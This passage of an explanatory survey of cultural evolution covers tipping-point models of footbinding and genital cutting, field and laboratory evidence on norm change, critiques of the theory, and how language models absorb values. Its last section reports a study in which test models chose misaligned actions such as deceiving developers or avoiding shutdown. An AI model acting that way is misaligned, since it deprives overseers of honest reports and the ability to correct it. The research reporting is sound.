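| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 |
| 100% | 12 | 0 |

Every family loses 2 if none has stopped the practice and nothing if all have, but the first family to stop loses 10. If fewer than 40% of families have stopped, those families do better to go back to the practice, and if more than 40% have, the rest do better to stop too. Families that marry among themselves should therefore end up either all following the practice or all without it.

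A campaign that convinces parents that the harm is worse than they thought lowers the tipping point. If they come to see the harm, c, as 6, the tipping point falls to 20%. Behaviour may not change until enough families act together, so Mackie advised reformers to measure progress by attitudes.

Chinese reformers also had a way to start below the tipping point. From 1874, members of anti-footbinding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Even a small group of families could do this without hurting their children's marriage prospects, as long as they could find enough suitable partners within the group. Each new member gave the others more potential matches, so members had a reason to recruit. One society eventually had 300,000 members.

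Mackie recommended the same method in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had already reinvented the pledge without knowing of his theory. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this reasoning, in which families gather at a festival and publicly declare that they will stop genital cutting.

### Girls at the spinning wheel

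In 2008 an eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi described the day her mother bound her feet. Her mother told her that they were too big and no one would want her, then took her home and made her sit and spin thread. Neighbours later paid the girl in money or steamed bread to spin for them. Bossen and Gates, who recorded this account, argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that girls' work explains footbinding better than concern about marriage does. They think footbinding kept young girls sitting still at dull work that supported the household, and that it died out when factory thread and cloth made the work worthless. Bossen told CNN (2017) that the image of footbound women as idle sexual trophies was "a grave distortion of history".

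Evidence about marriages gives their view some support. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) draws on interviews with 7,314 rural women. Of them, 99% had married, although only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Two-thirds of women did not marry into a wealthier family, and footbinding made no detectable difference to whether they did, except in Sichuan.

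This suggests that the loss from a failed match, m, was smaller than Mackie assumed, but it doesn't refute him. Parents act on what they expect, and a mother who believes that nobody will marry a girl with natural feet is unlikely to risk leaving her daughter's feet unbound. Most of these women also married when the custom was already in decline, and the model predicts that a family loses little by stopping once many others have stopped.

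There is modest evidence linking footbinding to handwork. *Economic correlates of footbinding* reports that across 11 inland provinces, girls who made goods for sale, wages or exchange were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as other girls, after allowing for wealth, birth year and other differences. In Sichuan the ratio was only 1.05. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the Sichuan result remained significant but the result for the 11 provinces did not. In the 11 provinces, a mother's own bound feet predicted her daughter's better than handwork did. Girls with bound feet spun about as much per day as girls without, so footbinding did not waste their labour, but it doesn't seem to have made them more productive either.

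Government bans had little apparent effect in the same data. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were about as likely to have had bound feet as those who hadn't. Some took off their bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on afterwards. Gates's interviewees also rarely remembered hearing reformers' messages. Mackie replied that reformers could have influenced villagers through the elite. He added that Gates had also found that footbinding ended quickly wherever it ended, and that it never came back, unlike some other customs that restricted women.

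Evidence from the coastal cities can't show which explanation is right, because the pledge societies and the cotton mills arrived there at about the same time. Both could also be true. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, found in archival data that footbinding was more common where men had better chances of rising in society, which made competition for husbands fiercer, and less common where families lost more by giving up women's labour.

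According to the blog post *What led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68% to 11% between 1905 and 1920. Deaths alone can't account for this fall, so many women must have taken their bindings off. A shift in expectations, or pressure from the authorities, explains such a fast change more easily than lost income from spinning does.

### Cutting rates in Sudan

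If families coordinate on genital cutting, nearly every community should have a rate close to zero or close to 100%. Efferson and colleagues checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013. Parents may lie to officials about cutting, so the team looked for physical evidence. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, usually in the summer before she starts school or earlier, and traces remain on her toenails for weeks. Photographers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls entering primary school, and during a routine medical examination doctors asked each girl about "purification", the local term for cutting.

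One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that did not. A statistical model in which communities varied continuously fitted far better than one with two types of community.

A village might still contain two separate groups, each marrying within itself and following its own rule, in which case attitudes should fall into two clusters. The team measured how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Attitudes instead formed a single cluster around a nearly neutral average. In a separate survey, some people in every community said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and others said it would not.

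Nearly all of the 45 communities had intermediate rates of cutting. Mackie's account allows for such a rate in a community that is midway through a rapid change, but if these changes are quick, a survey should catch only a few communities at that stage. The results therefore count against the idea that whole communities stay at a rate of 100% until a large enough group stops cutting together. Efferson and colleagues don't deny that marriage prospects matter to some families. As Efferson told the journalist Dewedar, they did not test any programme, so they couldn't say which kind works best.

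### Why there may be no single threshold

Families differ in how much harm they see in the practice, so the formula gives them different tipping points. With m = 10, a family that sees neither harm nor merit in it (c = 0) stops once half the others have. A family that believes its religion requires the practice might count it as a benefit of 4 (c = −4) and stop only once 70% of the others have. A researcher interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* uses the same two percentages as an example, and uses data on five generations of women to argue that practically every household has its own threshold.

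Imagine a community of 100 families with the following thresholds.

| Number of families | Share that must already have stopped before they do |
|---|---|
| 15 | none |
| 15 | 10% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 30 | they never stop |

The first 15 families stop on their own, which persuades the next 15. Once 30% have stopped, another 20 families join them. The change then halts at 50%, because the next group will stop only when 60% have. Families that cut and families that don't can live side by side indefinitely, as they do in Gezira, even though more than half of the families in the example respond to what others do. The Sudanese data are therefore evidence against a single threshold for everyone, but not against all social influence.

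Suppose that 50 of 100 families will stop cutting whatever others do, and 20 will stop once 60% have stopped. If a campaign persuades ten of the 50, the rate stays at 50%. If it persuades ten of the 20, the other ten follow and the rate reaches 70%. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr similarly advise policy makers not to target the people most open to change in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (2020). Public declarations may target those people. Vogt told the University of Zurich that a declaration could have "little or no effect" on families with private reasons for cutting.

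Private attitudes also seem to matter in West Africa. Kudo, comparing Burkina Faso with Mali, suspects that cutting has declined in Burkina Faso because people's preferences have changed. People there dislike the practice much more than Malians do. This is true of every age group, including people born before the government began its campaign against cutting, who were cut at much the same rate as Malians.

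### Films about a divided family

People in Gezira already disagreed about cutting, and Vogt, Mohmmed Zaid and colleagues (2016) made use of this when they produced four versions of a 90-minute film about an extended family. In some versions, relatives argued about whether to go on cutting the family's girls. The aim was to show local people disagreeing with one another, without foreigners telling them what to think. Vogt and her colleagues report that the films significantly improved attitudes towards uncut girls.

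Nature Asia describes two experiments. In one, researchers randomly assigned 189 people from five communities to watch one of several versions of a film. In the other, they randomly assigned versions to whole groups, with 7,729 people from 122 communities. The version with the most lasting effect showed relatives disagreeing about both moral values and a girl's marriage prospects. But the researchers measured each person's attitudes only once, either straight after the film or about a week later, which is a short time for a custom that parents decide on over years. They also did not record whether any viewer's daughter avoided being cut.

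### Tipping points in the laboratory

Researchers can observe tipping directly if they create a convention themselves. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had groups settle on a shared name for a picture, with rewards for agreement, and then added people who always used a different name. Once this committed minority reached about 25% of the group, the whole group consistently adopted its name. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the threshold would be 51% under standard economic analysis.

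A committed minority can win over the whole group because people judge what is normal from the few others they have recently dealt with. Suppose 25 people in every 100 always use the new name, and the rest use whichever name they heard more often in their last three meetings. By chance, about 16% of the rest will have met at least two users of the new name, and they switch. This raises its share to 37% of the group. As this repeats, the share rises to 48%, then 60%, and soon everyone uses the new name. If only 10 in 100 are committed, it stalls at about 17%. If people remember more meetings, the minority must be larger, and if everyone knew the true shares, it would have to be half the group. The 25% figure is therefore not universal, and Centola and colleagues expect it to vary with the setting.

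In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler ran an experiment in which participants' preferences gradually shifted until most would have gained from changing a norm, but anyone who differed from the others lost money. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports that a threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the harmful norm. Harmful norms often survived even when participants could choose the penalty for non-conformity, because they set it too high.

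Participants could easily give up a name for a picture because none of them believed that religion or decency required it. The experimenters could also give everyone the same incentives. A sharp threshold for changing a norm is therefore much more likely in these experimental groups than in a Sudanese village.

### What Saudi men believed about other men

People can also sustain a norm because they misjudge how many others support it. Until recently, Saudi women needed a male guardian's approval to work. In 2017, fewer than 15% of women over 15 were in the labour market, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. Yet *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021) reports that 87% of young married men supported women working outside the home.

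Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that young married men in Saudi Arabia substantially underestimated other men's support for women working outside the home. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of 500 married men the true figure, and these men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though they had to give up a gift card to do so. Four months later, more of these men's wives than of the other men's had sought work outside the home and gone to an interview for it. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who were told how many men approved were more likely to switch from a job at home to one outside it.

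This intervention worked without trying to change anyone's values, because the norm had already lost most of its support. It would not work in the same way in a village where most parents really favour genital cutting, since accurate figures there might persuade the doubters to conform.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. But the pattern was very different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family, so approval of working women in general may not extend to working mothers.

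### When campaigns stall or backfire

Laws against a custom can turn it into a symbol of resistance. Mackie reports that colonial attempts to outlaw genital cutting in Sudan and Kenya provoked a political reaction, and that the issue became a rallying point for Kikuyu nationalists in Kenya. He also mentions reports that people in parts of Uganda were taking up infibulation as an imagined return to African tradition. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, warn that campaigns from outside can cause a backlash, or lead parents to hide the practice, which makes a failing programme look successful. According to the University of Lausanne's summary of their research, outsiders also find it particularly hard to spread a new behaviour from one group to another. When families who have stopped talk mainly to one another, other families never see that stopping is possible.

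Parents who switch to a milder form of cutting may find it easier to stop altogether, but they also have less reason to. La Ferrara (2025), in research on Somalia, asks whether such parents are on their way to giving up the practice. In the marriage model with m = 10, a practice with c = 6 has a tipping point of 20%, while a milder one with c = 1 has a tipping point of 45%. According to Mackie, Egyptian Nubians gave up infibulation for the less severe form common among other Egyptians but did not stop cutting altogether.

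In a survey of research in developing countries, Yanagizawa-Drott and co-authors (2026) divide the reasons for an action into the value people place on the action itself, its material payoff, and what others think and do. Each campaign depends on one of these reasons mattering to families. A pledge will not persuade a family that values cutting for its own sake, and a health lesson will do little to persuade one that fears only for its daughter's marriage.

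### Other ways culture harms its carriers

Copying everything that successful people do can also spread a harmful custom. Suppose a rich family has ten habits, of which two bring a benefit of 5 each, one does harm of 4 and the rest do nothing. Someone who copies all ten gains 6, so the harmful habit spreads along with the useful ones. Copying others for status can have a similar effect. Mackie cites reports that the southern Sab of Somalia took up infibulation to raise their standing by emulating the noble northern clans.

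Other customs leave their holders with fewer surviving children but spread anyway because enough peers adopt them. If a practice cuts the number of surviving children by 20%, then 100 holders in an otherwise stable population leave 80 to replace them. The practice still spreads if those 80 win over more than 20 other people. A preference for small families can spread this way, though it is maladaptive only in the evolutionary sense, since the people who hold it may be better off.

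Mistaken beliefs can last because testing them seems too dangerous. Some Nigerian groups believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. Mackie calls this a belief trap, because a mother who doubts the claim would have to risk her child's life to test it.

Finally, a custom can outlive the conditions that made it useful, much as the copiers in Rogers's model keep doing what suited an earlier environment. On Mackie's account, footbinding began in the imperial palace. The Manchu rulers who took Beijing in 1644 opposed it, yet Chinese families went on binding their daughters' feet for nearly three more centuries.

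## What the human cases show about the theory

The evidence on footbinding supports part of Mackie's account and weakens another, and most of the other cases are similarly mixed. The table compares the cases, and its last column gives a judgement about each specific claim.

| Case | Proposed mechanism | Main evidence | Later work | Confidence now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk and lactase | Dairying changed selection on a gene | Ancient DNA, fat in pots | Confirmed selection, but milk use did not predict its strength | High for selection, low for its cause |
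| Copying tournament | Copying pays because others perform their best behaviour | Computer simulation | A second tournament agreed | High in the simulation, modest for real people |
| Fijian fish taboos | Women learn from respected elders | Interviews in three villages | Taboos elsewhere fit only in part | Moderate that they protect, low for how they arose |
| Bloodletting | Learners reshape ideas in a shared direction | Ethnographies, transmission chains | Other chain experiments found similar drift | Moderate |
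| Copying useless steps | Faithful copying preserves skills | Puzzle-box experiments | Most repeats agreed, but Aka children copied much less | High that people do it, moderate for why |
| Tasmanian tools | Groups with too few learners lose hard skills | Archaeology, a model | Critics disputed the losses and the model's assumptions | Low for Tasmania |
| Puppet games | Children infer and enforce rules | Experiments | Held in eight societies, but some protests had other causes | High for the behaviour, open whether it is inborn |
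| Sharing games | Punishment supports cooperation | Games for money | Contributions rose in 11 of 16 cities | High that societies differ, moderate for the mechanism |
| Turkana raids | Competition between groups spreads norms | Interviews, surveys | Rival explanations remain open | High that men punish cowards, low to moderate for group competition |
| Moralizing gods today | Belief in a punishing god makes people fairer to distant believers | Games in 15 societies | A larger sample found a small link, but reminders did little | Moderate for a small effect |
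| Moralizing gods in history | Such gods helped to build large states | Historical database | The team retracted its paper, but new data again put growth first | Low that the gods came first |
| Church marriage rules | Weaker kinship changed psychology | Comparisons of countries, regions and families | Allowing for shared ancestry cut one main estimate by three-quarters | Moderate for kinship, low for the Church's role |
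| Footbinding and genital cutting | Fear for a daughter's marriage keeps the custom going | Histories, surveys, school medical checks | Sudanese data did not fit a single threshold | Moderate that expectations matter, low for one tipping point |

People copy selectively in many of these cases. Fijian women learn from their mothers and some then consult respected elders, and apprentices in the nutrient game mostly chose the highest scorer. Several norms last because people expect consequences from others, such as a beating for cowardice or a refused marriage. Past events also explain differences that present conditions don't. In most South Asian groups the lactase variant follows steppe ancestry, and within one European country, children of immigrants differ according to where their mothers grew up.

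The results that have held up best come from small experiments that other teams can repeat, such as those showing that children copy useless steps when they learn to open a puzzle box. Researchers can't rerun history, so a claim about Egypt's past depends heavily on how they code the records, including how they treat gaps.

Several attempts to repeat small experiments with religious reminders have also failed, as Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cultural evolution*, a review of the field's theoretical problems. They add that sharing games measure how people cooperate but provide little evidence of how they acquired the beliefs behind it. The most reliable results therefore concern what individuals do over minutes or days, while the theory's boldest claims concern populations over many generations.

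### Loose definitions

In 2017 the Cultural Evolution Society published a survey of its members. They considered integrating knowledge from different disciplines the field's most pressing problem, about twice as important as the next. They also worried about how to define culture.

Culture is usually defined as a kind of information, but it is unclear what "information" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised in 2023 by Tim Lewens and Andrew Buskell) notes that Richerson and Boyd describe information as a mental state but also say that artefacts store some of it. Historians object that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman defined culture in a way that meant only the tools of population genetics could explain it (*Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*).

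This often does little harm, since a researcher can count fish taboos without a theory of information. It does harm when a definition settles the result in advance. Some researchers have defined high gods as gods who care about behaviour that helps people cooperate. Anyone who uses that definition and finds a powerful god in an uncooperative society can conclude that it wasn't a high god, so no evidence could count against the theory.

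Experiments on cumulative culture have a similar weakness. By definition, cumulative culture requires know-how that nobody could invent alone, but many experiments only compare a chain of people with one person given the same amount of time. If the chain solves a puzzle in an hour and the lone person would need three, the chain is faster but has done nothing the lone person couldn't do.

Accurate copying is also hard to define. If someone repeats a song with the same tune but in another key and with new words, a researcher who compares melodies will call the copy accurate and one who compares words will not. Geneticists can compare DNA letter by letter, but researchers who study culture have no such natural unit.

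Defenders reply that a loose general term lets researchers define it precisely for their own study. Acerbi and Mesoudi add that mathematical models cleared up many confusions that verbal arguments had caused in biology. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) compares a good model to a metro map, which omits the streets because passengers don't need them. These are good answers as far as the models go, but even when a model's terms are exact, researchers can measure something else, as studies of high gods and cumulative culture show.

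### Models that data seldom test

Nichols and colleagues consider the gap between models and data a persistent problem. Sometimes the data don't exist, and sometimes the mechanism in the model has no clear counterpart in real life. Even good data may fit several models equally well.

Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, gives the example of Henrich's model of how innovations spread. Marketing researchers already had such models, including one that Frank Bass published in 1969. In Bass's model, some people adopt a product unprompted and others imitate them. If F is the share of people who have already adopted it, the rate at which F grows is

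(p + qF)(1 − F)

where p is the strength of unprompted adoption and q the strength of imitation. The table compares a population with both (p = 0.01, q = 0.4) to one in which everyone imitates (p = 0, q = 0.413) and 2.3% have the product at the start.

| Year | Some adopt unprompted | Everyone imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 14% | 16% |
| 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 15 | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% |

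Researchers couldn't distinguish these curves with a survey of a few hundred buyers. Houkes concludes that Henrich's model either restates Bass's in terms of social learning or differs from it in ways that real sales figures are unlikely to reveal. He also objects that learners in the Tasmanian model can, with enough luck, reach any level of skill in one step, which fits badly with the field's usual claim that no individual could invent a complex technique alone.

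The field's leaders admit part of this. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, write that new kinds of genetic data rapidly improved statistical methods in population genetics, and that cultural evolution has not yet had a comparable advance. As a remedy they point to Deffner and colleagues, who used simulated data to show how a researcher can go from designing a study to analyzing it. Because the researcher knows what process produced the simulated data, they can check whether the analysis finds it.

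*Lessons for Theory from Scientific Domains Where Evidence is Sparse or Indirect* argues that formal models also help people notice when the available evidence can't separate competing theories. One example is the calculation that evidence from one village isn't enough to tell whether its people conform mildly or copy at random.

### Poisonous cassava and stories told afterwards

Critics also charge that researchers start with a custom that works and then make up a history in which cultural evolution produced it. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, closely examines a favourite example of the theory's defenders, the way the Tukanoan people of north-west Amazonia prepare bitter cassava.

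Tukanoan women peel and grate the roots, then wash and squeeze the mash to separate the fibre from the starch and liquid. They boil the liquid at once to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for up to 48 hours before baking them into a bread called casabe. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured how much of the root's cyanide-releasing compounds remained in the bread.

| Time the fibre and starch stood | Share of the compounds left |
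|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 24 hours | 7.4% |
| 48 hours | 3.2% |

Henrich argues that nobody could have worked out the value of waiting, because the mash has already lost its bitterness and the poisoning is slow. When Dufour asked women why they grew such toxic varieties, they said their mothers had grown them. In Henrich's account, people copied successful, prestigious and healthy neighbours without knowing why, and the safer method built up over generations.

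Lewens objects that this leaves the origin of the custom unexplained. If nobody can detect any benefit from waiting, the first woman who waited had no reason to do it again. Her health would have been a poor guide too, because she might have fallen ill from something else, and neighbours who noticed her good health could not have known that it came from her bread rather than her other habits. Also, according to Dufour's figures, waiting one day removes almost nothing, so a family that moved towards the full 48 hours in small steps would have gained very little at first.

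Lewens thinks taste is a better explanation. The mash ferments as it stands, and Tukanoan people say this gives the bread an open texture and a sourdough flavour, which they prefer. Women taste one another's bread at communal meals and admire those who bake it well. They may also have known more about the poison than Henrich allows, since one woman told Dufour that freshly grated mash could kill her chickens.

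On this account the custom protects people partly by luck, although Lewens suggests that people may like fermented food because it was good for our ancestors. He accepts Henrich's general claim that the technique accumulated over generations and rejects only the idea that people copied blindly. Robert Boyd has also emphasised blind copying, according to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of his book *A Different Kind of Animal*.

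Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing communities that eat bitter cassava. If taste matters most, communities that prefer thin, unfermented bread should wait less time before eating the root and have more cyanide in their bodies, however carefully they copy their elders. Many communities process the root less effectively and suffer serious disease as a result, but popular accounts of cultural evolution's successes rarely mention them.

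Defenders of the theory have a good argument where researchers made their predictions in advance, as they did for the dice games on moralizing gods. The argument is much weaker for fish taboos and cassava processing, where researchers knew that the custom worked before they explained it.

### Power and meaning

In 1999 the historian Joseph Fracchia and the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that an evolutionary scheme leaves out power and each society's particular history, which they considered most important in cultural change. The anthropologist Adam Kuper objected that ideas don't come in separate units. Someone's idea of God makes sense only together with their ideas about sin, forgiveness and much else. Nichols and colleagues add that many models treat people like identical molecules in a gas, which can encourage the view that people, particularly outside the West, simply absorb their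 culture.

Several cases support the complaint about power. Nyangatom elders gain from raids that younger men fight. Empires brought moralizing gods to many of the regions in the Seshat database. In the marriage model of genital cutting, every family counts equally and the girls have no say.

Defenders answer that models can include power and meaning. Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment covers how groups force people to obey. Baum and Richerson distinguish practices that each person can adopt alone, such as a way of preparing acorns, from policies that change only when several people act together, such as a ban on marrying close kin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes newer models of the links between ideas, in which what people already believe affects what they will accept next. In one, people who learn to be conservative stop learning, so open-minded people can become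 conservative but not the reverse.

This reply shows that the omission isn't built into the theory, but not that researchers have corrected it. Nichols and colleagues still list coercion and institutions among the things modellers have yet to analyse properly.

### Does Darwin add anything?

Critics say that memes explain little without psychology, and in 1991 the philosopher Elliott Sober raised a similar doubt about models of cultural evolution in general. He allowed that the models would be useful if social scientists were bad at working out what individual choices add up to in a whole population.

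Richerson and Boyd reply that nearly everyone is bad at this, and the history of the field supports them. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman built their first models in the 1970s partly in response to claims that genes determine intelligence. In a simplified version, suppose that a child's test score, measured from the average, is half of one parent's score plus chance, and that genes play no part. The correlation between that parent and the child settles at 0.5. A researcher who assumed that only genes make families alike would double this figure, as a standard calculation does, and conclude that genes explain all the differences between people, when in fact they explain none. Few people would have guessed Rogers's paradox either.

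These successes depend on working out how individual learning and choices add up across a population, not on natural selection. *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), an essay by Daniel Nettle, distinguishes cultural evolutionary thinking, which studies how individual learning affects whole societies, from "cultural Darwinism", which treats cultural change as Darwinian selection. Lewens had earlier argued that Boyd and Richerson's best work is the first kind. Houkes replied that this defence concedes too much, because models that only add up individual choices often reproduce what marketing researchers and others already know.

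He proposed a more ambitious theory with two connected processes of selection. In this theory, natural selection shaped people's ability to learn from one another, and selection among cultural items, such as arrowheads, gradually improved them. The ability spread because it allowed improvements to accumulate. Houkes admitted that the existing models did not show this.

In his 2024 book, Lewens accepts that selection among cultural items happens, but considers it one process among several and not a necessary one. The human cases fit his view better than one that makes selection necessary. Selection by results is clear in the nutrient game, but people's expectations about colour blocked most of the improvement. In other cases, taste, reasoning and conquest account for much of the change.

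Applying Darwinian ideas to whole societies is harder still. Nejad Kourki (*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, 2025) argues that theories of how single cells joined into organisms don't carry over to human groups, because societies typically don't reproduce as units. Critics also question whether it is group selection when people copy a neighbouring group's way of preparing food because it benefits each person who copies it. Richerson and his colleagues have answered that they don't mind what it is called, but the name matters if it implies that groups evolved to serve their members.

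Some researchers would rather modify the tools borrowed from biology than abandon them. Biologists picture evolution as a walk across a landscape where height represents fitness and each step is a small mutation, so a population can get stuck on a low hill. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* extends the mathematics to things that people do but genes don't, such as collaborating and building designs from separate modules.

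### What would count against the theory

No observation is likely to refute the claim that people learn from one another and that this changes societies. The psychologists Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton complained in 2016 that the field has no theoretical core that yields clear predictions, and that it redescribes the traits of groups as adaptations after the fact.

The individual hypotheses can be tested, and some have failed clear tests, including the simple milk account of lactase and the single tipping point for genital cutting. Researchers responded by revising the particular account and keeping the general theory. Biologists do the same when one explanation based on natural selection fails, so this is not a fault in itself. But it means researchers need to test the theory against a definite rival.

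One rival explanation is that people mostly respond to their present circumstances. If so, families who moved to a new country would soon behave like neighbours with the same income, schooling and legal rights. Differences between the children of immigrants from different countries count against this, though the differences are small and the families did not move at random. The claim that people inherit values culturally would be seriously weakened if a study followed families whom officials had settled by lottery and found that the families' origins had no effect on their children's values.

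The favoured ways of copying may also matter less than the theory assumes. In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza reported that Aka children learned practical skills overwhelmingly from their parents, and according to Fogarty and colleagues, later studies have replicated and refined that finding. If parents do most of the teaching in most societies, the objection that critics raised to the Tasmanian model applies to many other models. Settling this would take records of who learned what from whom while a custom was still spreading, and the interviews on Yasawa were done too late to provide them.

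## How language models take up values and conventions

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, so its habits come from what people, or other models, have written. Its developers can list that text, change part of it, train the model again and compare the results. Researchers have no such record for Yasawa, and they cannot repeat a village's upbringing with one part changed. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes chatbots as a new channel of cultural transmission, since people now learn from programs that learned from people.

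### Where values can enter

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, across billions of passages. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct one more probable. To predict what a 1920 newspaper would print about working wives, the model needs some grasp of what the paper's writers thought of them.

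Post-training turns a general text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce chosen answers to sample requests. In preference optimisation, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them. Values can therefore enter through the opinions in the pretraining text, the choice of sample answers, the raters' preferences and the wording of the principles.

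Researchers usually measure a model's values by the positions it takes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic such as immigration as the average probabilities that its answers support it, oppose it or stay neutral. This measure does not show whether anything inside the model resembles a human conviction.

### What the pretraining text contributes

Models trained only on old text show the effect most clearly. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe pretraining talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie to complete sentences based on old opinion polls. Its completions described spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable and marriage between races as unsuccessful. The researchers then had 240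 people in Britain and the United States talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, and guess its moral judgements. Before and after the conversation, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

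GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training, so the date of the training text may not explain the whole gap. Talkie's training data accidentally included some text from after 1930, and Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge its answers during post-training. Both flaws would probably have made talkie's opinions more modern, so they are unlikely to explain its old-fashioned answers.

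A model may reproduce a prejudice only in response to certain prompts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. One of them continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, while a larger one continued a neutral opening for a news item with a birth notice. These are single samples, but they show why a few harmless answers reveal little about what a model has absorbed.

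In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. Two of the models also received millions of invented documents, about 1% of their text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in risky situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and made it choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

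| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents with good examples helped more than removing bad examples, and the effect carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. The effect also lasted through post-training. When both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

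However, after post-training, the model trained on the bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and his colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. In the tests, the models only had to pick the better of two printed options. A model that does this well may have learned to recognise a good answer, but it may not behave well in a long task with real tools. The researchers could afford only one training run per model, and their models are far smaller than the ones most people use.

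### What post-training contributes

Bhatia and colleagues tracked four base models through post-training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on the models' positions, and it acted early. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that probability barely changed, and the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. GPT-3.5 was known for neutral replies, so the Llama model probably learned neutrality from them.

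Preference optimisation usually changed these positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data took nearly the same stance. If a rater chooses the clearer of two neutral answers about immigration, for example, the model learns nothing about which stance to prefer. There were exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate change by 0.27, a sizeable change. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took clearly different stances, preference optimisation could change a model's values, though how much depended on the method.

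Training data often contain more of one group's opinions than another's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied this balance on purpose. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers, and trained models on mixtures running from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. They then calculated

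agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's most common answer.

On reworded versions of the questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, which is conformist transmission in the strict sense. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for instance, agreement with Democrats would typically exceed 70%. The pattern remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it was not just a result of always printing the likeliest answer, which would make a model choose an option with a 70% probability every time. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed close to the share in the data, as in neutral copying. On questions whose content was absent from the training data, the models' answers shifted in the same direction by a smaller amount, so they had learned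 more than a list of answers.

How easily an existing leaning could be removed depended on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every model back to the middle. Under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of answers, a balanced mixture left strongly partisan models close to where they had started, and shifting them took a clear majority of opposing answers.

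Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pick up another model's political leanings from text that contains no opinions. They had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three test sets, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models took on some of the partisan models' leanings. A human pupil, by contrast, would learn nothing about a teacher's politics from copying only her sums. So even a complete list of a model's training text may not show where its values came from, unless the list also includes which model wrote the answers.

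### Human biases in retelling

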